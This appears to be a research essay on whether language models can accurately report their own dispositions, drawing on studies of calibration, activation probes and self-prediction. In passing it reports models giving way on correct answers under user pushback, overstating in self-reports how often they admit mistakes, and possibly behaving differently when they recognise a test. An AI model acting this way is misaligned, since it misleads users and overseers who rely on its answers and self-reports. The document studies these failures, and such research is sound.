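# Can language models that misjudge what they know report their own dispositions accurately?

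## The question and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People mostly ask these models about the world, but they can also ask a model about itself, and researchers and developers sometimes treat its answers as evidence about the model. How strong that evidence is depends on what the question was about.

We can ask three questions about the same model. Will it get a particular trivia question right? If someone asked it to finish the sentence "Early in 1931, the", what would be the second word of its reply? How often would it drop a correct answer if the user objected without giving a reason?

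A researcher needs an answer key to check the trivia forecast, so a model can get the forecast wrong simply because it is wrong about the world. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will predict that it will answer correctly and then get the question wrong, even if it could have said exactly which answer it was about to give.

A researcher can check a model's forecast of the second word of its output without an answer key, by giving the model the prompt in a fresh conversation with random sampling switched off and reading the output. In an example from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), the model continues the sentence with "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct forecast is "of", whether or not the sentence is historically accurate.

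The pushback forecast concerns a rate, so no single output can settle it. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured that rate by asking a model four-option exam questions, objecting to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", letting the model reply freely and then recording its final choice. The forecast should be compared with the share of right answers that turn wrong over several hundred questions or more. When allowed a full reply, three small open models changed between 3.6% and 19.7% of their right answers to wrong ones, depending on the model and the set of questions.

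The pushback rate still depends a little on the answer key, since the key determines which first answers count as correct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) make this point about their own tests in *Strangers to Themselves*. Whether a model makes a forbidden tool call depends only on what the model does. Its exam accuracy depends fully on the key, and its rate of giving way under pushback falls in between. A model may therefore forecast its exam accuracy badly because it doesn't know the subject, but that could not explain a bad forecast of its forbidden tool calls.

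A model can also be right and confident and still abandon its answer. Lee found that Qwen3-4B, one of the three, abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

### Dispositions, values and goals

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a language model's tendency to give up correct answers when a user objects. The term comes from philosophy, where the standard examples are fragility and solubility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dispositions in terms of stimulus conditions and characteristic manifestations. For solubility, the stimulus is being put in water and the manifestation is dissolving.

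In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis rejects the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, on which a fragile thing is just one that would break if struck. He credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. The analysis fails because a thing might gain or lose the disposition at the very moment the stimulus arrives. A related practical problem with language models is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test as a test, and the test then misses the tendency it was meant to find. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect this.

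The conditional also needs loosening because the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs, so researchers usually score a disposition as a rate. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied 25 models giving social advice. They sampled 20 replies to each scenario and counted how many recommended, for example, the empathetic course of action over the detached one.

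The conditions are part of the disposition, and small changes in them can matter a great deal. When Lee made the model OLMo-2 7B give its final answer immediately after an objection, it never changed its answer. When it could write a full reply first, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers. A claim that this model gives in under pressure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much the model may write before its final answer.

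Values and goals are broad dispositions. A value is a tendency to favour one consideration over others when they conflict. Blandfort and Pawar quantify this by asking a model in how many of 100 situations it would put one named value ahead of another. A goal is a tendency to act, across many situations, in ways that promote some outcome. This is close to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of desire, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), on which an agent desires an outcome if it is disposed to choose actions that would promote that outcome if the agent's beliefs were true. An agent with false beliefs can pursue a goal and repeatedly fail to achieve it, so one failure to promote an outcome is weak evidence that the agent lacks the goal.

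These dispositions are also harder to check because they are broad. Caving under pushback has a fairly definite trigger and a definite response, but honesty has indefinitely many triggers and responses, and any test samples only a few of them.

A self-report is a model's answer to a question about itself, such as a percentage, a choice from a list or a rating of agreement with a statement. Researchers can measure a self-report separately from the disposition it describes. In *AgentHabit* (2026), fourteen models chose from a list how they typically handle their own mistakes, with instructions to report their typical behaviour rather than their ideal. They picked explicit admission in 96.4% of their answers, but its average frequency when they worked on tasks was 22.9%.

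A researcher can compare a model's predictions about its behaviour with what it does without deciding whether it has experiences. *AI Wellbeing* notes that philosophers who explain belief and desire through dispositions sometimes include dispositions to have conscious experiences, alongside dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states. But a disposition need not involve experience, as the solubility of salt shows, and counting how often a model abandons its answers involves only behaviour. If a model predicts that it would change its answer five times in a hundred, a researcher can run a hundred cases to check, but those cases would not test a prediction that it would feel uneasy about changing its answer.

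Taubenfeld and colleagues applied this restriction when they adapted psychological questionnaires written for people. They changed an item about what the speaker does when upset to one about what the speaker recommends to someone who is upset. They dropped items such as "I sweat when anxious" and explicitly set aside whether models are sentient.

### Fine-tuning, activations, probes and correlation

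A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on chosen examples that each pair a prompt with a desired reply. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 30,000 examples to predict their own behaviour. Each prompt described a hypothetical request, and the desired reply was a fact about the model's actual output for that request, such as its second character.

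Fine-tuning can give a model a new disposition or teach it to describe one it already has, but it is hard to do one without the other. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so a model could be partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns input into output. They change with every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes, while the weights stay fixed during a conversation. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in OLMo-2 7B. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment, such as a judgement a system is now making, from standing attitudes, which are inactive most of the time.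 An active attitude would show up in a neural network's activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input and learns to predict something from them. Lee used one to predict caving before it happened:

- For each question that a model had answered correctly, Lee recorded the activations just before the answer, at a point when the user had not yet objected.
- Lee labelled each case by whether the model later gave way, and fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability.
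- Lee then tested the predictions on questions outside the training set, both with and without the probability that the model had assigned to its chosen answer.

For Qwen3-4B with full replies, that probability alone predicted caving with a score of 0.797, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the probe raised the score to 0.841. The probe alone was never clearly a better predictor than the model's confidence, and in the smallest of the four runs, combining it with confidence didn't improve the prediction. A successful probe shows that the model contains some information about how it will behave, but only asking the model can show whether it can use that information to answer a question about itself.

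Many of the experiments on self-report come down to a correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a model forecasts how often it will give way in four exam subjects, and a researcher then measures the rates (the figures are invented):

| Subject | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| History | 5% | 10% |
| Law | 15% | 20% |
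| Physics | 10% | 30% |
| Medicine | 20% | 40% |

The formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is a forecast, y is the measured rate, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, 12.5 and 25. Multiplying each forecast's distance from its average by the matching distance for the measured rate, and adding up the four products, gives 200. The squared distances add up to 125 for the forecasts and 500 for the measured rates, and the square root of 125 × 500 is 250. So r is 200/250, or 0.8.

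That is a high correlation for forecasts that are, on average, half the true rate. The model in the example predicts well where it is more likely to give way, but badly understates how often it does. Correlation measures only whether the forecasts follow the pattern of the true rates, so researchers need a separate measure of error for how far the forecasts are from those rates. If a model answers 0% for every subject, its forecasts have no ordering and r is undefined, which Blandfort and Pawar count as zero.

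*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research on people in which broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours at more than about 0.20, while a person's stated intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47.

The meaning of r also depends on what the entries in the two lists represent. Blandfort and Pawar correlate across situations, such as exam subjects, which tests whether a model can tell where it is more likely to misbehave. Kocielnik and colleagues correlate across about 54 runs of the same model on the same task, with different sampling settings and instructions, which tests whether the model's behaviour shifts when its stated intentions do. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, so an r of 0.4 would mean different things in the two studies.

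### Why developers are tempted to ask

Behavioural tests find out what a model does by watching it, but they cover a small fraction of the situations that a deployed model meets. Blandfort and Pawar argue that coverage is worst for long tasks that involve tools or several parties. Such tests take a lot of work to build and run. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the model plays an airline's customer-service agent with a policy of about 1,300 words and a simulated customer who keeps demanding something the policy forbids. Each task takes eight episodes of up to 40 steps, whereas asking the model how often it would break the policy takes one short prompt.

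Self-reports are attractive because they are cheap, but Kocielnik and colleagues note that they are useful only if they predict behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that developers could also ask a model about its goals, including unintended ones that would be hard to infer from the training data. This would be most valuable if models had privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same evidence could not use. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, also raise the possibility of asking models about their beliefs and goals instead of relying on complex analysis of their internals.

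In their survey, Liu and colleagues also discuss confidence in factual answers, reports of internal states and descriptions of learned behaviour under the single heading of metacognition, a term on which they find no consensus. Using one word for all three makes it easy to assume that a conclusion about one ability applies to the others.

The best-known results on how well models judge what they know concern factual questions, and they are mixed. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that models tend to be overconfident. They distinguish calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, from discrimination, how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. A model can do badly on either measure when it predicts whether its trivia answers are right, but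 that is not by definition a mistake about how it behaves when a user objects.

Language models often misjudge whether they know a fact. Is that a good reason to distrust their reports about their own dispositions, values and goals?

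## What models misjudge about their own factual knowledge

A model's confidence in its factual answers can be badly calibrated and still distinguish right answers from wrong ones well. It can also be well calibrated and distinguish them poorly. Only poor discrimination leaves users unable to tell good answers from bad.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Researchers often measure calibration by expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in it that are right:

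ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all bins. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

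Suppose that models A and B each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A says 90% every time. All ten answers fall into one bin, so its ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Model B says 95% on its six right answers and 85% on its four wrong ones, which fall into two bins:

ECE = 6/10 × |1 − 0.95| + 4/10 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.03 + 0.34 = 0.37

Model B has the larger calibration error, but its AUROC is 1. A user who learned that its 85% answers are wrong could discard all four of them. With model A, the best a user could do is read every 90% as 60%, which would reduce the ECE to 0 but wouldn't identify any mistakes.

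ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, all of B's answers would fall in the 80–100% bin, and its ECE would drop to 0.31. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, so model B (0.29) scores better than model A (0.33).

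### How overconfident models are

In 2022, researchers found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, and concluded that language models "mostly" know what they know. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The models did this fairly well, but their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

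Later tests have mostly found overconfidence, though how much depends heavily on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

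Science trivia and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test in which only the difficulty changes. They told a model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They checked these probabilities against US government life tables. On average, the models gave a probability of 34.2% for the 1-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

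Confidence fell as the questions got harder, but not as much as accuracy did. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A headline figure such as "nine points overconfident" therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

Some models now do about as well as a person on *ConfidenceBench*, which includes questions that a model could hardly know the answer to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. But five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always saying 25%.

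One volunteer is a weak human baseline. Good calibration on one test also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) quizzed several models on reading values from chart images. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8% confidence but got 84.3% right. GPT-5.6-sol was almost equally confident and got 97.1% right. Claude Fable 5 also got 97.1% right but averaged only 89.3% confidence.

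Predicting success before attempting a task is a slightly different problem, because the model has no answer to inspect. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, though Claude models seemed to be improving.

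In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even though they could see their earlier failures. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, nevertheless learned to turn down more contracts and made more money.

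The models' choices were close to what would be rational if their stated probabilities of success were correct. Those probabilities were therefore a good guide to which contracts the models would take, despite being poor forecasts of success. This is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the models gave each estimate and decision together and may just have kept them consistent.

On longer programming tasks, which can take dozens of steps, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve during the task.

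Overconfidence can be far larger on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its forecasts for the 87 conjectures suitable for the test averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%, giving an ECE of 0.513. Forecasting 50% every time would have given a better Brier score.

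The model's forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but they are too high to use as probabilities of success. The overconfidence probably looks worse here than it would on an arbitrary list, because choosing problems by the model's own high estimates favours the ones that it overrates.

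### Whether the confidence is specific to the model

A model could achieve good discrimination without knowing anything about its own strengths, by judging which questions are hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models can also assess their own chances of answering a particular question correctly, in a way specific to each model, without first working out the answer.

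Moran and Whiting tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The benchmarks cover factual recall, academic knowledge, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. The factual questions normally come with a Wikipedia paragraph, which they removed. They asked each model a yes-or-no question about whether it could answer without the paragraph, and separately checked whether it could. For every benchmark except law, they also asked models that had succeeded with full information whether they could have succeeded without it.

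Suppose every model ranked the questions in the same order from easy to hard and answered yes up to some cutoff. A more cautious model would have an earlier cutoff, so whenever two models disagreed, the less cautious one would have answered yes.

Moran and Whiting found roughly this pattern on the factual questions. They used tetrachoric factor analysis, which treats each yes or no as a sign of whether a hidden degree of confidence falls above or below a threshold. The method estimates how closely the hidden values agree across models, so two models that rank the questions in the same order count as agreeing even if their thresholds differ. A single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation between questions in the models' confidence.

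The pattern was weaker for academic knowledge and law. The method's assumptions failed in mathematics and programming, so the researchers treat those results as exploratory. The thresholds were fairly stable across benchmarks. A model that answered yes unusually often on one tended to do so on others.

The models' actual successes fall largely along one scale, so relying on a shared confidence scale would be sensible if that scale were accurate. On the factual questions, the confidence scale and the performance scale had a correlation of 0.59. When Moran and Whiting left out the questions on which nearly all the models succeeded or failed, or nearly all said yes or no, the correlation fell to 0.23. Most of the apparent accuracy had come from questions that were obviously easy or obviously impossible.

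The more direct test compares models in pairs. If the models' "yes" and "no" answers reflect their own abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions where Claude says "yes" and Gemini says "no", and worse where the answers are reversed. Moran and Whiting call this pairwise calibration and measure it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if confidence and performance are unrelated. The average tau was 0.037 on factual recall, 0.025 on the harder mathematics benchmark and 0.072 on the easier one.

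Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. A strong model that says yes often and a weak model that says no often will score above zero, even if neither has any information about particular questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics one.

The researchers traced that exception to the way reasoning models respond. These models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. When asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, they often solved it and reported how it went. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median tau was 0.129. It was not statistically significant in pairs of two reasoning models. Trying a problem is a good way to find out whether you can do it, but the researchers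 were looking for knowledge that models had in advance.

The yes/no answers also left out information that was present in the models' reasoning. For most of the benchmarks, Moran and Whiting asked one typical model about each question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They then built a deliberately crude classifier from features of the question and of the model's reasoning, such as counts of "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On the legal questions, Gemini Flash's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than chance, while the classifier scored 0.788. The classifier also beat GPT-4o's confidence on academic knowledge and the easier mathematics. In every case, the average confidence of all the models predicted a model's success about as well as, or better than, its own confidence did.

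The study's main weakness is that yes-or-no answers are coarse. The pairwise test treats two models as agreeing even if one barely favors yes and the other is certain. Removing the paragraphs may also have made some questions ambiguous. The study could therefore have missed a weak model-specific signal, but these models clearly didn't show a strong one.

### One predictor for many models

If most of what predicts success is the same across models, one predictor should work for many of them. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had already found that it does in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 69.35% of the time and Qwen's 69.0%.

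When the predictors could also see Llama's answer, Qwen did clearly better than Llama. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's better knowledge of the subjects, which would help it recognise a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it.

The researchers then fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. On average, it was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than eight predictors each trained on one model's record. On Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, it did slightly better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers (80.0% against 78.7%). For Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, it had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for the confidence the researchers extracted from Llama's own output probabilities.

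The shared predictor had an advantage because it saw about eight times as many examples as each of the separate ones. The result therefore shows that a long record of how models perform helps prediction more than whatever a model can add about itself, but it doesn't show that a model can add nothing. The 2026 version of *Generalized Correctness Models* adds a third dataset and limits the claim about self-prediction to "several settings".

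When moved from exam questions to trivia, the predictor still discriminated well but was poorly calibrated. Its AUROC on trivia was 0.896, as good as that of a predictor trained on trivia, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Adjusting its percentages with 5% of the trivia data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

### A small signal of the model's own

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons of this kind can hide private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, any two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions. A predictor that picks up signs of Qwen's success will therefore predict Llama's success quite well, even if Llama also has useful signals of its own.

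The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They gave each question to three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and recorded the activations at the question's last token. To predict whether a given model would answer correctly, they trained one probe on that model's own activations and others on the activations of other models.

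Across all the questions, probes on a model's own activations had little or no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The probe on the model's own activations did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

The factual advantage of about 5% is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the model's own activations closed, not a gain of five percentage points. When the researchers repeated the test with a 32-billion-parameter model added, the three smaller models' advantages ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The largest was Gemma's on a trivia dataset, where the published figures imply that the best outside probe scored about 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own scored about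 0.53. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging gave larger gains, up to 0.081.

The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think this fits with each model retrieving facts from its own memory as it handles the question. The difficulty of a mathematics problem would depend more on the problem itself, which any model can read. Much of what the probes used, though, was just familiarity with a topic. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance.

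The design may exaggerate the size of the private signal. A probe on Qwen's activations can learn to use signs of Qwen's own success, which always give the wrong prediction for Llama on questions where the two models differ. But this could happen only if Qwen's activations carried information specific to Qwen, so the objection casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

These results are compatible with Moran and Whiting's. One study tested what models said, and the other tested what information a classifier could extract from their activations. The models themselves may be unable to use that information.

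### How a signal can be missing from what a model says

A probe applies its own learned weights to a model's activations, while the model's later layers apply different weights to produce the output "90%". The two calculations may therefore use different information.

A simplified case has two activations per question. The first tends to be high when the model is going to be right, and the second determines how confident it sounds:

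| | First activation | Second activation | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it will get right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Question it will get wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 | 90% |

A probe that reads the first activation can tell the two questions apart perfectly, but the stated confidence is the same for both because it depends only on the second activation. The two readings are orthogonal, so changing one does not change the other.

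In real models, stated confidence seems to be largely separate from the internal signal that predicts accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found the direction in a model's activations that predicts accuracy to be nearly at right angles to the one behind its stated confidence. They brought the two closer by adjusting the activations while the model was running.

Some small models hardly vary their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. On the same questions, probes had AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8. The paper calls this a "readout failure". In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes also beat stated confidence in all three domains tested.

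*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) covers a related case, in which a model works from corrupted input. The model's activations clearly reflected the corruption, but its stated confidence depended mainly on whether the final answer looked plausible.

These comparisons are uneven because the probe is trained on many labelled examples of right and wrong answers, while the model has usually had no such training in stating its confidence. Hidden activations also don't always predict correctness much better than the model's expressed confidence does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, against 0.62 for a calibrated confidence score.

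Training may explain part of the gap. Moran and Whiting point out that training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no credit for expressing uncertainty and no extra penalty for confident errors. Michael and colleagues suggest that human raters may also prefer answers that sound confident. Neither study tested its explanation.

A more practical response is to train the model to state what the probe finds. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) does this with reasoning models by fitting a probe, fine-tuning the model to state the probe's estimate as its confidence, and then discarding the probe.

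### What confidence training teaches

Training can greatly improve a model's confidence estimates, but the model may not learn quite what the researchers intended. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They fine-tuned each model, together with a probe on its activations, to predict its accuracy before answering, where accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

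The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from numbers the models wrote and the second from the probe. The fine-tuned version could no longer answer the questions itself, so it was in effect a specialised copy making predictions about the original.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the predictions really followed accuracy or followed something else, which they call output consistency. This measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option:

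consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it assigns all the probability to one option.

Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is correct and 1% if it is wrong.

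On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the trained confidence followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, it had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new topics, the same model's confidence followed consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The model badly overestimated its chances of being right on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing, although its true accuracy was often lower.

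The same thing happened across subjects. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. The further a question was from the training data, the more the models' confidence resembled consistency. Their confidence also began to track consistency early in training, and accuracy only later.

Yax and colleagues liken the accuracy signal to an outside observer's knowledge. A model learns which topics it is good at by seeing how it performs on them, and this is little help on other topics. Consistency is available for any question, because it comes from the model's own distribution over answers. It is also the best a model can do without an answer key if, as they suggest, a firmly held false belief produces the same internal signal as a true one.

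The experiments suggest that a bad forecast of accuracy can contain correct information about the model. When a trained model assigns high confidence to a question that it always gets wrong, it is mistaken about the answer, but its confidence correctly indicates that it would choose the same option again. The experiments cover only small models that answered without writing out any reasoning.

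## When a report draws on access that outsiders lack

Even when a model's answer is wrong, its confidence can correctly indicate that it would give the same answer again. But an outsider who had seen the model answer similar questions might predict this too, and then there would be little point in asking the model.

Asking a model about its dispositions is most worthwhile if it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence cannot use. The term comes from philosophy, where it refers to the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. You can tell you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to go by what you say and do.

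### A model that guesses its own temperature

A good guess can look like privileged access. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), describe a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks improbable ones more often. Comsa and Shanahan count the judgment as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because it was accurate and the temperature had helped to cause it.

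Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, and the person correctly says they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore count a report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

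In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), with instructions to make them factual, "crazy" or neither. All four nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting was. In a second test, other models read the sentences and judged the temperature of the model that wrote them. The writers were no more accurate than the readers, and neither group did better than chance.

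A model is unlikely to have access to its temperature, because temperature is applied only after the network has computed its probabilities. These failures are therefore weak evidence about what else a model might be able to report. But the case shows why researchers need to compare a correct self-report with what an outsider could have said.

The comparison matters even when researchers take the right answers directly from a model's activations. In some experiments, they use the activations to compute a label for each text, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new texts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated two such tests with simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before the network has processed it. The classifiers did at least as well as the models. In one of the tests, the researchers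 also made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the texts, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

### The self-prediction experiment

Binder and colleagues built the comparison with an outsider into their 2024 experiment, and later studies have adapted their method. It has four steps:

1. They gave a model a prompt, such as a sequence of animals to continue, with random sampling switched off, and recorded its reply.
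2. They worked out a simple property of the reply, such as its second character, whether it was an even number or whether it favoured the option that would make more money.
3. In a separate conversation, they asked the model a hypothetical question about that property, which it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.
4. They fine-tuned the model on questions of this kind with the correct answers, then tested it on datasets that they had kept out of the training.

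The questions were about a property of the model's reply because a model asked for its whole reply could ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the prompt.

Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. That could have been because the training examples revealed patterns in how GPT-4o behaves, which any model could learn. So Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour:

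| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A lack of examples didn't seem to be the problem either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. For GPT-3.5, the weakest model, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

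The trained models could also predict how often they would give different replies. Suppose that a model, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast of the second character would give "a" a probability of 70%. On animal sequences, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average error on such forecasts from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, but GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was still 21.3 points after the equivalent training. The training examples included only the most likely reply to each prompt, so they contained no direct information about how often other replies would occur.

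In a follow-up, the researchers changed the model's behaviour and checked whether its predictions changed too. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. This also changed its replies to other prompts. On prompts where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

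The method failed on longer replies. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story or the length of their reply. They also did no better on most other tests of self-knowledge, or at coordinating with copies of themselves.

The most relevant failure comes from a test in which Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Its predictions were right 74.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behavior, was right 76.5% of the time, so the test gave no evidence of privileged access.

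### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may succeed by self-simulation, which means working out the reply internally and then reporting a property of it. In their example, the network's earlier layers might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and its later layers might pick out the second letter, "u". This would explain the trouble with longer replies, since a model can't compose a whole film review internally before it produces its first token. It might also explain the pushback result, because the model would have to simulate its first answer, the objection and its second answer.

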